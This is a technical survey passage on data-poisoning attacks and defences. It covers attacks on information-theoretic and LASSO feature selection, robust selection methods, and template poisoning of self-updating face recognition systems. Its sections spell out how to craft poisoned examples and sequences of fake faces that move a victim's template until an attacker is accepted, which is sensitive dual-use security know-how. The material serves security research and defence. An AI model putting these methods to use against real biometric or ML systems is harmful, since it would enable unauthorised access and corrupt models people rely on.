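Liu and Ditzler published the first poisoning attack on a selector of this type in *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (2019). Their second attack, in *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (2021), works against any selector that starts with the most informative feature and adds others one by one. A wrong first choice also affects later choices, because the selector compares every other feature with it.

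The attacker chooses a "fake best" feature and adds examples until it shares more information with the label than the true best feature does:

1. List the combinations of values that the two features and the label may take. Every value must occur in the training data, and the label must occur there together with the value of at least one of the two features.
2. For a budget of $q$ examples, find how many of each combination to add so that the fake best feature gains as much as possible on the true one. The optimiser treats these counts as continuous and then rounds them.
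3. If the fake best feature is still behind, increase $q$ by one and repeat.
4. Fill in the remaining features of each added example by copying a randomly chosen real example.

Suppose 100 examples are divided equally between two classes. The best feature matches the label in 90 of them (0.53 bits of mutual information) and another feature matches it in 80 (0.28 bits), with equal numbers of mismatches in each class. The attacker adds 12 examples, six per class, in which the weaker feature matches the label and the stronger one does not. The weaker feature now matches in 92 of 112 examples (0.32 bits) and the stronger one in 90 (0.29 bits). With 10,000 clean examples in the same proportions, the attacker would need to add more than 1,000. The attack has to change the overall distribution of the data, so the number of added examples it needs grows with the training set.

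Liu and Ditzler tested seven selectors, including mRMR, on 16 datasets with 13 to 2,000 features. Each selector kept 15% of the features. On five datasets, the stability index that Xiao and colleagues used in 2015 fell to about 0.2 for the most damaging choice of fake best feature. The table shows the effect of these choices on mRMR for five datasets, with error rates for a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree.

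| Dataset | Clean examples | Added examples | Nearest-neighbour error | Decision tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 134 | 54 | 10.9% → 21.0% | 10.5% → 24.8% |
| DNA splice sites | 2,382 | 1,888 | 10.6% → 16.4% | 5.1% → 16.8% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 126 | 4.6% → 12.3% | 4.1% → 13.6% |
| Satellite images | 4,827 | 381 | 11.2% → 11.9% | 10.4% → 10.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,195 | 768 | 22.6% → 20.4% | 24.9% → 26.4% |

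The attack on mRMR typically needed about one added example for every three clean ones, far more than most attacks on classifiers. Liu and Ditzler attribute this partly to their restrictions on the added examples, and a search without those restrictions needed fewer added examples on the four datasets they tried. They do not state whether they trained the classifiers on the poisoned examples, so some of the extra error may not come from the choice of features.

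They describe the poisoned examples as indistinguishable from real ones but did not test this with an outlier detector. Copying a real example and replacing two features and the label can break their relationship with the other features, which a detector might flag. The attack would need changes to work against backward elimination, which starts with all features and removes them one by one.

Attacks designed for other learners can also destabilise these selectors. Gupta, Golota and Ditzler found that gradient-based poisoning significantly reduced the stability of MIM, mRMR and a related selector on five datasets.

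### Small changes to every example

The attackers described so far add new examples. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, Li, Lai and Cui instead studied an attacker who sees the whole dataset and changes the existing target values $y$ and features $X$. The attacker can change every example, but a budget limits the overall size of the changes.

To suppress a feature, this attacker minimises its squared weight $w_j^2$, and to promote one, the attacker maximises it. For the remaining features, the attacker minimises the squared difference from the original weight to make the change in the model less noticeable. The full objective is a weighted sum of these terms.

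To get a useful gradient for unselected features, Li and colleagues replace each absolute value $|w_j|$ in LASSO's penalty with a new variable $u_j$ and require $-u_j \le w_j \le u_j$. Minimising the sum of the $u_j$ pushes each one down to $|w_j|$, so the problem has the same solution as before. They then replace the constraints with a smooth logarithmic barrier:

$$\min_{w,u}\; \lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j u_j - \frac{1}{t}\sum_j \log\big(u_j^2 - w_j^2\big).$$

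The barrier rises to infinity as $w_j$ approaches $\pm u_j$. As $t$ grows, the solution approaches that of LASSO. At any finite $t$ the optimality conditions are differentiable, and implicit differentiation gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y} = (X^\top X + D)^{-1}X^\top,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\big(t(u_j^2 + w_j^2)\big)$. A similar formula covers changes to the features. The attacker follows the gradient, projects the altered data back to within the budget and repeats.

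The smoothing also shows which unselected features are close to entering the model. With a single feature, $X^\top X = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, LASSO selects the feature once $X^\top y$ exceeds 1. With $t = 100$, the derivative of the smoothed weight with respect to $X^\top y$ is 0.011 at $X^\top y = 0.2$ and 0.095 at $X^\top y = 0.8$. The exact LASSO derivative is zero at both points.

One experiment predicted the octane rating of 60 petrol samples from their spectra at 401 wavelengths. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths and brought in two that LASSO had ignored. The model explained 97.9% of the variation in the test data before the attack and 69.4% after it, although the test set contained only 12 samples.

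Another experiment attacked group LASSO, which selects features in groups. The model estimated the directions of four signal sources from simulated measurements at 30 sensors. The attack hid one source and created a false one elsewhere by changing only the measurements. Li and colleagues say the changes look like ordinary noise, but the attacker could alter each measurement by up to 1.5, 15 times the standard deviation of the simulated noise.

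### Correct features and accurate weights

The support is the set of features with non-zero weights in the true model. Some defences guarantee that the learner recovers the support under attack, while others guarantee only that the prediction error, or the error in the weights, stays small. When some features are near-duplicates, a model can predict well with the wrong features. This would matter to a drug company looking for the gene that causes a disease, but perhaps not to the developer of a spam filter.

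A limit on the error in each weight guarantees the right support only if the true nonzero weights are large enough. Suppose the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and each estimate is off by at most 0.1. The first two estimates are then at least 0.4 and 0.2, and the third is at most 0.1 in size, so a cut-off between 0.1 and 0.2 separates them. If the error can reach 0.2, the second estimate may be as low as 0.1 and the third as high as 0.2, so no cut-off is guaranteed to separate them.

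Feature selection can be stable but wrong. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) tested a robust method on materials data in which the relevant features were known. The method chose almost the same features at every level of contamination, but never exactly the right set. Two of the candidate features had a correlation of 0.995.

### The trimmed inner product

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, designed a defence to recover the support. The true model uses $k$ of $p$ features. The data contain $n$ authentic rows, each an example with its target value, and up to $n_1$ rows that an attacker has filled with anything at all. The method takes four steps:

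1. For each feature $j$, multiply its value in every row by the row's target value, which gives the products $x_{ij}y_i$.
2. Discard the $n_1$ products with the largest absolute values.
3. Add up the remaining products to get the score $h_j$.
4. Select the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores, and use $h_j$ as the weight of each selected feature.

Without the second step, this would be an ordinary filter. Suppose the products of a relevant feature over ten authentic rows add up to 7.0, and the largest is 1.2. The products of an irrelevant feature add up to 0.1, and the largest in absolute value is −0.6. An attacker adds a row with a product of −7 for the relevant feature and 20 for the irrelevant one, so the untrimmed scores become 0 and 20.1. With $n_1 = 1$, trimming removes both new products and restores the scores of 7.0 and 0.1.

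A more careful attacker chooses products just small enough to survive trimming, such as −1.1 and 0.55. Trimming then discards the authentic products 1.2 and −0.6 instead. The scores become 4.7 and 1.25, and the selection is still correct. A poisoned product can survive only if trimming discards an authentic one at least as large in magnitude, so each poisoned row can change a score by at most twice the magnitude of the largest authentic product.

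Chen and colleagues proved that the method recovers the right features with high probability if the number of corrupted rows is at most on the order of

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{k}\,\log p}.$$

This result assumes that the authentic features are independent and have no extreme values, that the relevant weights are of similar size, and that the noise is no stronger than the signal. It also requires at least on the order of $k\log p$ authentic rows. If the number of relevant features quadruples, the tolerable share of corrupted rows halves. The result omits a constant factor, so it does not give an exact number of rows for a particular dataset.

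### Why robust LASSO can fail

Robust versions of LASSO usually replace the squared loss with one that grows more slowly, such as the Huber loss, which is linear for large errors. They can recover the correct weights even when a constant share of the target values is corrupt, if the features are clean. Chen and colleagues proved that if the attacker can also change the features without limit, a single corrupted row can make any standard convex method of this type select the wrong features.

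Suppose the target equals the first feature plus noise, and the second feature is irrelevant. The attacker adds a row with features (0, 1000) and target 1000. A model that uses only the second feature fits this row perfectly, while a model that uses only the first predicts 0 and misses by 1000. Even under a linear loss, that error may outweigh all the errors on the clean data. The trimmed inner product discards the huge product for the second feature and selects the first. A limit on feature values, as in the PDF malware detector, would also prevent this particular attack.

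Searching every subset of rows and features for the best fit does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues showed that this search can fail once about $3n/(k+1)$ rows are corrupted, and concluded that trimming tolerates more. Ignoring constants, though, trimming tolerates more under their formulas only when $\sqrt{k}$ is larger than $\log p$. With $p = 4{,}000$ features, this requires $k$, the number of relevant features, to be above about 70.

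In simulations with 4,000 features, ten of them relevant, and 1,600 authentic rows, the trimmed method found more of the relevant features than LASSO or a robust LASSO, especially when many rows were corrupted. Shrinking unusually large feature values or discarding the rows that contained them did not help the robust LASSO much.

Chen and colleagues also built the trimmed inner product into LASSO in *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (2013), and Liu built it into the elastic net in *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (2015). Despite its similar name, *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) exempts the largest weights from the penalty and does not discard suspicious data.

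Later methods tolerate a constant share of corrupted examples, however many features are relevant. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) presents the first efficient algorithm that does this when both features and target values may be corrupt, with a bound on the error in the weights. In *Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2026) prove that their method recovers the set of relevant features in both linear and logistic regression. Their method combines LASSO's penalty with a trimmed likelihood, which leaves out the examples that fit worst.

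### Stability selection

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, runs an ordinary selector on many random subsamples, usually of half the data, and keeps the features chosen in more than a set share of the runs. With 100 subsamples, each subsample can change a feature's share by at most one percentage point, however extreme its data. Averaging the features' weights instead would remove this limit, because one enormous weight could dominate the average.

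A few poisoned examples can still reach most of the subsamples. If one example out of 200 is poisoned, half of all subsamples of 100 contain it. If five are poisoned, only 3% of the subsamples contain none of them. If a single poisoned example is enough to mislead LASSO, it can reduce the share of subsamples in which LASSO selects a relevant feature to about 50%, which is too low if the threshold is 60%. Smaller subsamples help, since 59% of subsamples of 20 would contain none of the five poisoned examples, but they give the selector less data.

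In *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, Werner (2021) found that keeping a fixed number of top-ranked features is generally more robust than using a threshold. Werner also proposed discarding the models that fit their own subsamples worst, since these subsamples probably contain the most contamination. With five poisoned examples and 1,000 subsamples of 100, about 30 subsamples would contain no poisoned examples, and the final selection could rely on those. Werner recommends the method when contamination is likely to be low but not zero. The method might miss poisoned examples that barely worsen the fit.

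These defences assume that most of the data are intact, so their guarantees do not cover Li's attacker, who can change every example. Werner points out that no selector can find the relevant features if an attacker replaces every target value with zero. With 100 features, that means changing fewer than 1% of the entries in the data table. An attacker could make the change less obvious by using plausible random values instead of zeros.

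Research on poisoning feature selectors is still sparse, and no new attack designed for them appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on robust selection mostly tests outliers that follow a fixed rule, which may be easier to resist than points an attacker has optimised. Even fixed-rule outliers can cause serious errors. In *Robust Dual-Regularized Variable Selection under Outlier Contamination* (2026), every method performed worse in the harder simulations, and two of the existing methods selected features no better than chance.

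## Moving a stored face template through automatic updates

Some face recognition systems keep learning after a user enrols, and an attacker can exploit this without computing an attack gradient. In the simplest design, the system stores one average per user and learns by adding another image to that average. A short formula then gives the best poisoned points, as one did for the classifier that compared two class means.

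### One template and two thresholds

In face verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares their face with the stored template for that identity. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, studied a system that enrols each user with $n$ images, turns each image into a vector of features, and stores the mean of these vectors, the centroid $x_c$. When somebody presents a face with features $x$, the system computes the matching score

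$$s(x, x_c) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - x_c\rVert},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If the score reaches the acceptance threshold $t_c$, the system lets the person in. If it also reaches a stricter update threshold $\theta_c$, the system assumes that the image really shows the user and adds it to the template:

$$x_c' = x_c + \frac{x - x_c}{n}.$$

This procedure is called template self-update. The system labels its own training data, so if an attacker's fake face scores high enough, the system labels it as the victim's.

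Each threshold defines a sphere around the centroid. A score of at least $\theta$ means a distance of at most $1/\theta - 1$, so an update threshold of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.25 and an acceptance threshold of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.43.

The features came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a collection of face images varies most and describes each face by its position along them. The calculation can be reversed, so an attacker who has chosen a point in feature space can turn it back into a picture of a face and print it.

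### Why systems update themselves

A few enrolment images cannot cover every lighting condition, pose and expression, and faces age. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, followed more than 400 people for over two and a half years at a German test centre. Match scores fluctuated more from day to day than over the whole period, so on this time scale everyday variation may matter more than ageing. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020) compared recognition with and without template updates on photographs spanning a long period, and found that updates still help systems built on neural networks.

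Commercial products differ in when they update a stored template. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may keep the data from a successful match and use them for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode, Face ID captures the face again and adds the result to the enrolled data for a limited time. Optic ID, the iris recognition in Apple's Vision Pro headset, updates the enrolled template after every successful authentication. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) note in *Biometric Backdoors* that Windows Hello, by contrast, asks for a PIN or password before an update. They add that current systems generally use the same threshold for acceptance and updates, because a stricter update threshold would make the template lag behind changes in the user. The shared threshold gives an attacker a larger region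 to work in than the 2012 system did.

### The shortest route from one face to another

The attacker wants the system to accept their own, undisguised face as the victim's. They present a series of fake faces, each close enough to the current template to trigger an update, until the victim's centroid has moved to the attacker's template $x_a$.

Biggio and colleagues took the geometry from Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a study of the kind of mean-based intrusion detector that Barreno and colleagues modelled in 2006. The attacker has perfect knowledge of the features, the victim's centroid, the update rule and both thresholds.

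Let $r$ be the update radius and $a$ the direction from the victim's original centroid to $x_a$, as a vector of length 1. The attacker places a poisoned point at $x_c + b$, where the length of $b$ cannot exceed $r$. The update moves the centroid by $b/n$, and only the part of this movement along $a$ brings it closer to the attacker. That part is largest when $b$ points straight along $a$ and has its full length, so the best poisoned point is

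$$x = x_c + r\,a.$$

Each fake lies at the edge of the update region, on the line joining the victim's template and the attacker's. When the centroid moves, the region moves with it, so the next fake can look slightly more like the attacker.

Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, writes the same step as an optimisation in which the attacker looks for the point closest to $x_a$ that still triggers an update. The two versions give the same result until the centroid is within one radius of $x_a$. The closest point is then the attacker's own template, so the attacker can stop using fakes and let the system learn from their real face.

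### How many fake faces it takes

The number of fakes depends on what the system does with old images. Suppose first that it keeps $n$ fixed, which amounts to discarding a little of the old average at every update. Each fake then moves the centroid by $r/n$, however many came before. Measured in update radii, the distance covered after $i$ fakes is

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n},$$

and covering a distance $D$ takes $nD$ fakes.

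If the system keeps every image, $n$ grows by one with each update and each fake counts for less than the one before:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Solving for $i$ shows that the attacker needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ fakes, the same exponential bound as for Barreno's detector. The next table shows the results of both formulas for a template that starts as the average of ten images.

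| Distance in update radii | Fakes needed, old images discarded | Minimum number of fakes, all images kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 64 |
| 3 | 30 | 191 |
| 4 | 40 | 536 |

The minimum is fairly tight. Adding up the fractions for a distance of two radii gives 68 fakes, compared with the bound of 64.

The two rules differ much less at the start of an attack. After five fakes, the centroid has moved 0.50 radii if the system discards old images and 0.39 if it keeps them all. After 20, the figures are 2.00 and 1.07.

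The system also accepts the attacker well before the centroid reaches the attacker's average face. With an update radius of 0.25 and an acceptance radius of 0.43, an attacker two update radii away starts 0.50 from the centroid. If old images are discarded, each fake moves the centroid by 0.025, so after three fakes the attacker's average face is within the acceptance radius. Individual photographs vary around that average, so some will be accepted earlier or later.

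The formulas printed in 2012 wrongly divide the distance between the templates by the threshold $\theta_c$ instead of by the radius $1/\theta_c - 1$. For a threshold of 0.8 and a distance of 0.50, the printed formula gives about 6 fakes instead of the correct 20 when the system discards old images. It also implies that a stricter threshold shortens the attack, when it actually lengthens the attack by shrinking the update region.

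### Other ways of discarding old images

Kloft and Laskov asked whether a cleverer choice of which image to discard would restore exponential growth in the number of fakes an attacker needs. Discarding a random image gives linear growth on average. They call discarding the oldest image "essentially equivalent", but it is somewhat worse for the defender because the fakes first push out genuine images, which by then lie further back than the average. If ten enrolled images all sit at the original centroid, an attacker needs only 13 fakes instead of 20 to move the template two radii.

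Another rule discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the stored data. The attacker then has to choose both which stored point to replace and where to put the new one. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 stored points in 2 to 100 dimensions, adding 500 poisoned points in each run. The attack again progressed linearly, and it was faster in higher dimensions. In high dimensions, this rule did worse than keeping $n$ fixed.

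A limit on the attacker's share of the updates helps far more. Suppose that a share $\nu$ of all updates comes from the attacker and the rest from the victim, whose images scatter around the original centroid. With $n$ fixed, the average movement per update, in radii, is

$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}.$$

The victim's images pull the template back harder the further it has moved, so its average displacement levels off at $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the updates and $D$ is measured in radii. An attacker who supplies one fake image for every genuine one cannot move the template more than one radius on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it two radii, the attacker must supply more than two thirds of all updates. A phone whose owner unlocks it dozens of times a day would therefore be much harder to poison than a door that the victim uses once a week.

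This limit assumes that the system learns from all the victim's images throughout the attack. Kloft and Laskov themselves call this assumption artificial and later drop it. In a face system, the victim's images start to fall outside the update region as the template moves away from them, and those outside no longer pull the template back.

### The experiment of 2012

Biggio and colleagues photographed 40 people with a commercial webcam, in two sessions about two weeks apart, with different lighting and expressions. They collected 60 images of each person, 2,400 in all. For each person, they used ten images to compute the PCA features and the centroid, ten more as validation images to set the thresholds, and the remaining 40 to test the system. On the validation images, 1% of impostor attempts passed the acceptance threshold and none passed the update threshold.

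Even without an attack, the genuine acceptance rate was below 50% for several users, meaning the system rejected them more often than it accepted them. The false acceptance rate was around 1% for most users, as intended.

The attack was a simulation in which only the attacker's samples updated the template. Each of the 40 people was attacked by each of the other 39, for a total of 1,560 simulated attacker-victim pairs. In the pair that Biggio and colleagues describe in detail, it took 20 fakes to replace the victim's template, but the system already accepted 40% of the attacker's own images after ten fakes.

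When the system discarded old images, most attacks finished within 10 to 20 fakes. Biggio and colleagues thought that in many settings an attacker could not make more than ten attempts without being caught, so they looked closely at the early stages. The next table summarises the results for most victims, averaged over the 39 attackers.

| | Attacker's acceptance rate | Victim's acceptance rate |
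|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | about 1% | varies, below 50% for several users |
| After 5 fakes | 10–20% | almost unchanged |
| After 10 fakes | near 50% | much lower |

After five fakes, the attacker's chance of being accepted had risen at least tenfold, while the victim would hardly have noticed a change. After ten, the system was more likely to accept the attacker than the victim. These figures are averages over attackers, so they could hide large differences between attackers who resemble the victim and those who don't.

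When the system kept all images, replacing the template completely took far more fakes, as expected from the theory. The attacker's acceptance rate still rose significantly after a few fakes, which is consistent with the theory because the two rules differ little at the start. Cutting the number of enrolled images from ten to five halved the number of fakes needed under both rules and left the acceptance rates at the corresponding stages almost the same.

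With $n = 10$, finishing in 10 to 20 fakes means the typical attacker started between one and two update radii from the centroid. The threshold probably explains much of this short distance. If the update region reaches almost to the nearest impostor image in the validation data, most other people will lie only a little more than one radius from the centroid. A stricter threshold would have lengthened the attack.

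### Several templates, other matchers and less knowledge

The 2012 attack worked on one recognition method, with one template per user and an attacker with full knowledge. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) extended it to several templates per user, other matching algorithms and attackers with limited knowledge, and reported that it still succeeded.

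A system with several templates can store recent images separately instead of averaging them. Russu describes a simple policy in which a new image that passes the update threshold replaces the most similar stored template. An attacker needs to plant only one template of their own to impersonate the victim, but must spoil most of the stored templates to lock the victim out. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) therefore recommends using several templates to reduce the effect of a lockout attack.

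The same policy can make impersonation faster if the system accepts and learns from any face that is close enough to a single stored template. A fake at the edge of the update region then becomes a template, a full radius closer to the attacker, and the next fake can start from there. Moving two radii takes two fakes instead of 20. The victim's other templates stay intact, so the victim has no reason to complain. If the system instead averages the scores over all templates, the untouched ones lower the fake's score and slow the attack.

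An attacker with limited knowledge knows the algorithm and the thresholds but has never seen the victim's template. They find a photograph of the victim, for example on a social network, that is similar enough to the template to trigger an update. Roli and colleagues show an example with five averaged images in which replacing the template took 14 fakes. An attacker with perfect knowledge needed fewer, nine in an example from Russu's thesis. With either level of knowledge, the attacker had a high chance of getting in after submitting half of the fakes.

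Limited knowledge slows the attacker only slightly because every fake that triggers an update enters both the real template and the attacker's estimate of it. With $n$ fixed, each update multiplies the gap between the two by $1 - 1/n$, so for $n = 5$ about a third of the gap is left after five fakes. An attacker whose estimate is off by 0.4 radii has to place the first fake within 0.6 radii of the estimate to be sure of an update, but can take longer steps as the gap closes. By this calculation, covering two radii takes 12 fakes instead of the 10 needed with an exact estimate.

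The attack still depends on a good starting photograph. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the limited-knowledge attacker in the 2013 attack used the image in the whole test set that was closest to the victim's centroid. A real attacker would need many photographs of the victim to find one that good, and could not tell which it was without the template. A poor choice might never trigger the first update. Lovisotto and colleagues also object that the earlier work ignored rejected attempts, even though Face ID, for example, requires a PIN after five failures.

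### Adapting to change and resisting attack

Biggio and colleagues conclude that a system has to trade adaptability against security, because the rule that adapts faster is also easier to poison. Suppose a user grows a beard and all their new images lie at a new position in feature space. With $n$ fixed at 10, ten updates move the template 65% of the way there. In a system that keeps every image, ten updates move it 50% of the way if the system starts with only the ten enrolment images. They move it only 8% of the way if the system has already learned from 100 more images of the clean-shaven user. By then the template is also very hard to poison, so the best time to attack is soon after enrolment.

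Changing $n$ or the update threshold cannot separate the user from the attacker, because the same formula applies to both their images. Doubling a fixed $n$ doubles the number of fakes an attacker needs, but it also roughly doubles the number of genuine images the template needs to follow a real change. Halving the update radius doubles the length of the attack if the system discards old images. If the system keeps them, it raises the minimum number of fakes in the earlier example from 64 to 536. A smaller radius also excludes more of the user's own images, especially the unusual ones that the system could learn most from.

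This compromise turned out badly in the 2012 experiment, where the update threshold was so strict that, for most users, no genuine image in the test data triggered an update. Most users therefore got no benefit from self-update, yet the system was still open to poisoning. Biggio and colleagues measured the security side of the trade-off carefully, but not how much accuracy the faster rule gains when faces really change.

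Extra proof of identity can ease the trade-off. Requiring a PIN before each update would stop an attacker who doesn't know it, but would inconvenience the user somewhat. Kloft and Laskov also analyse a detector that stops learning when it raises too many false alarms. A face system could similarly suspend updates when the user keeps failing to get in, although the victim's acceptance rate had hardly changed after five fakes. In *Adversarial biometric recognition*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) propose sanitisation, which here means undoing suspicious updates.

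### Would printed faces pass the sensor?

Every attack of this kind assumes that the camera accepts a fake. Biggio and colleagues suggest printing the images on paper, a standard way to deceive face recognition, but they did not test printed images on a camera. Printing and photographing an image alters it slightly, and the optimal fake lies exactly at the edge of the update region, where a small error can prevent the update. A careful attacker would aim further inside, which increases the number of fakes needed. Placing each fake at 80% of the radius would raise it from 20 to 25.

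Many phones accept a printed photograph. The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them (64%) with a printed picture of the owner. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that a consumers' association fooled 92 of 133 phones (69%) with a photo. Face ID is harder to fool because Apple trained its matching on infrared and depth images and added a separate neural network to detect photos and masks. The photo tests used pictures of the owner, and they do not show whether the phones that failed also update their templates.

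Lovisotto and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an attacker who can get printed images past the sensor could print a photograph of the victim and gain access without poisoning anything. The assumption that printed images will be accepted is therefore most realistic for systems that an attacker has little need to poison.

Poisoning still has an advantage over a photograph, because the attacker needs no fake once the template has moved. This matters at a door with a guard, or if the manufacturer later improves the detection of photographs. But the advantage lasts only as long as the victim keeps the poisoned template. Lovisotto and colleagues note that the attacks of 2012 and 2013 lock the victim out by replacing the victim's template, and that a user who is repeatedly rejected will probably enrol again. An attacker could stop after about five fakes to avoid this, but in the 2012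 experiment that left an average acceptance rate of only 10 to 20%. Lovisotto and colleagues' own attack, on deep face recognition models, aims to make the system accept both the attacker and the victim, and assumes no direct control over what the sensor records.

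## Template poisoning in deep face recognition and how to detect it

The attacks of 2012 and 2013 relied on features from principal component analysis, which an attacker can convert back into a picture of a face. Current systems instead use neural networks, which developers train on photographs of thousands of people to produce feature vectors that are close together for the same person and far apart for different people. The trained network also works for people outside the training set, so a phone only has to store the feature vectors of its user's enrolment images and compare new faces with them using a simple matcher.

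An attacker can still calculate where in feature space a poisoned point would move the template most. But no formula turns that point back into a face, so the attacker has to search for an image whose features are close to it. If a camera has to record the image, the attacker can change only what a person could wear or hold up, and pose, lighting and sensor noise also shift the features. If the resulting features fall outside the update region, the system rejects the image, and a few rejections in a row may trigger a PIN request.

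### Injecting edited photographs

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their 2020 attack around these limits. Their attacker knows the network, the matcher and the threshold, has one photograph of the victim, and has never seen the stored template. They added coloured glasses to photographs of the attacker and used an optimiser to adjust the colours, moving the features in stages from the attacker's towards the victim's. The attacker begins with a version close enough to the victim to pass. As the template moves, versions closer to the attacker's face also pass. The attacker estimates which version the system will just accept by practising on photographs of other people, and 79–83% of these estimates were right.

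The injections were simulated on image files from a public collection. Nobody wore the glasses in front of a camera, and the test systems had no check for fake faces.

The experiment tested three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50), whose feature vectors have 512 to 4,096 entries, each with three matchers. The centroid matcher measures the distance to the average of the stored vectors, and the nearest-sample matcher the distance to the closest one. The third, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the user's images without examples of other people. Lovisotto and colleagues set each threshold at the equal error rate, where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. These rates ranged from 0.9% to 3.0%.

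Each template began with ten images, and the system added every face it accepted and discarded none. The table shows for how many of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs the attack succeeded, meaning that the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The ranges cover the three networks, and failed injections count as attempts.

| Matcher | Weight of stored images | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
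|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Centroid | recent images count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | recent images count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| One-class SVM | equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| One-class SVM | recent images count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The success rate after ten attempts therefore exceeded 70% in every combination. Attacks succeeded fastest against the nearest-sample matcher because one planted image is enough to bring the attacker within range. The centroid matcher took longer to compromise, but keeping all the old images did not prevent the attack. Under the centroid update formula, ten fake images can move a ten-image template by at most 0.67 update radii. The acceptance radius equals the update radius in this system, so that movement is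 enough for any attacker whose average face starts within 1.67 radii of the template.

The victims would have noticed very little, because the system rejected them hardly more often than before. The 2013 attack, by contrast, locked its victims out within about ten fakes. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger enrolment set and to the update rule, which never discards images and so keeps the victim's own.

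The system here uses the same threshold to accept a face and to update the template, so every fake that updates the template also unlocks the device. As with printed photographs, the only further advantage the attacker gains from poisoning is being able to unlock the device later without a fake.

An attacker who doesn't know the network has to compute the images on a surrogate. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this with the same three networks and a second FaceNet trained on different photographs. Success after ten attempts ranged from 5% to 30% and averaged about 14%. For 85% of pairs, the attack failed at the start because no image computed on the surrogate passed the target's threshold. Sharing an architecture gave no clear advantage. Against the second FaceNet, images from the first succeeded in 22–27% of cases and images from ResNet-50 in 23–30%. The attacker still had some help, because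 the practice runs on other people's photographs used the target system itself.

### One image against a support vector machine

Two years earlier, *Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) had shown that a single image could poison a face authenticator. The target was a support vector machine that used features from a deep network, and the most successful attacks pushed the authentication error above 50%. Garofalo's master's thesis, *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system* (2018), gives a fuller account. The attack computes the poisoned point with the 2012 gradient method for support vector machines, then searches for small changes to a photograph that bring its features close to that point. In one example, the computed point raised the error to 23% and the finished photograph to 21%.

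The damage depended heavily on the number $n$ of training images and on the one-class machine's parameter $\nu$, which limits the share of those images that the model may leave outside its boundary. The machine gives each training image a weight of at most $1/(\nu n)$, and the weights sum to 1. The third column of the next table shows this cap, and the last two columns show the average error on test images.

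| $\nu$ | Training images | Largest possible weight of one image | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.67 | 3.3% | 40.1% |
| 0.10 | 30 | 0.33 | 3.3% | 22.4% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 0.22 | 2.2% | 15.5% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 0.17 | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.11 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.20 | 90 | 0.06 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The error falls as the cap falls. In the top row of the table, one image can supply two thirds of the model, and most of the new errors came from the system accepting strangers. Garofalo recommends starting with a high $\nu$ and lowering it as the user's images accumulate.

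This attacker has far more power than the 2020 attacker. They know the training images and all the settings, and their image enters the training set without first having to match the user's face, an assumption Garofalo calls unrealistic. The thesis also attacks only one user, and it measures errors across many strangers rather than whether one chosen attacker gains access. Its results are better evidence about the settings of a one-class machine than about the risk to a phone.

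### Restoring an earlier template

Template sanitisation, which Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2015, relies on a difference in movement. Genuine images scatter around the user's average face, so their effects on the template partly cancel, while a poisoning attack keeps pushing the template the same way. Russu describes the procedure for a system that stores one centroid per user:

1. Keep a record of the last $k$ centroids.
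2. After each update, measure the distance between the current centroid and the one from $k$ updates earlier.
3. If the distance is at most $d_s$, the sanitisation radius, keep the update and move the window forward by one.
4. If the distance is larger, restore the centroid from $k$ updates earlier and, if desired, alert an administrator.

The radius has to be small enough to catch an attack at full speed. If $d_c$ is the update radius and $n$ the fixed number of images in the average, $k$ fakes at the edge of the update region move the centroid by $k\,d_c/n$, so Russu requires

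$$d_s \le \frac{k\,d_c}{n}.$$

$d_s$ must be strictly smaller than this limit, because step 3 allows a movement of exactly $d_s$. With $n = 10$, $d_c = 0.25$ and $k = 4$, the limit is 0.1.

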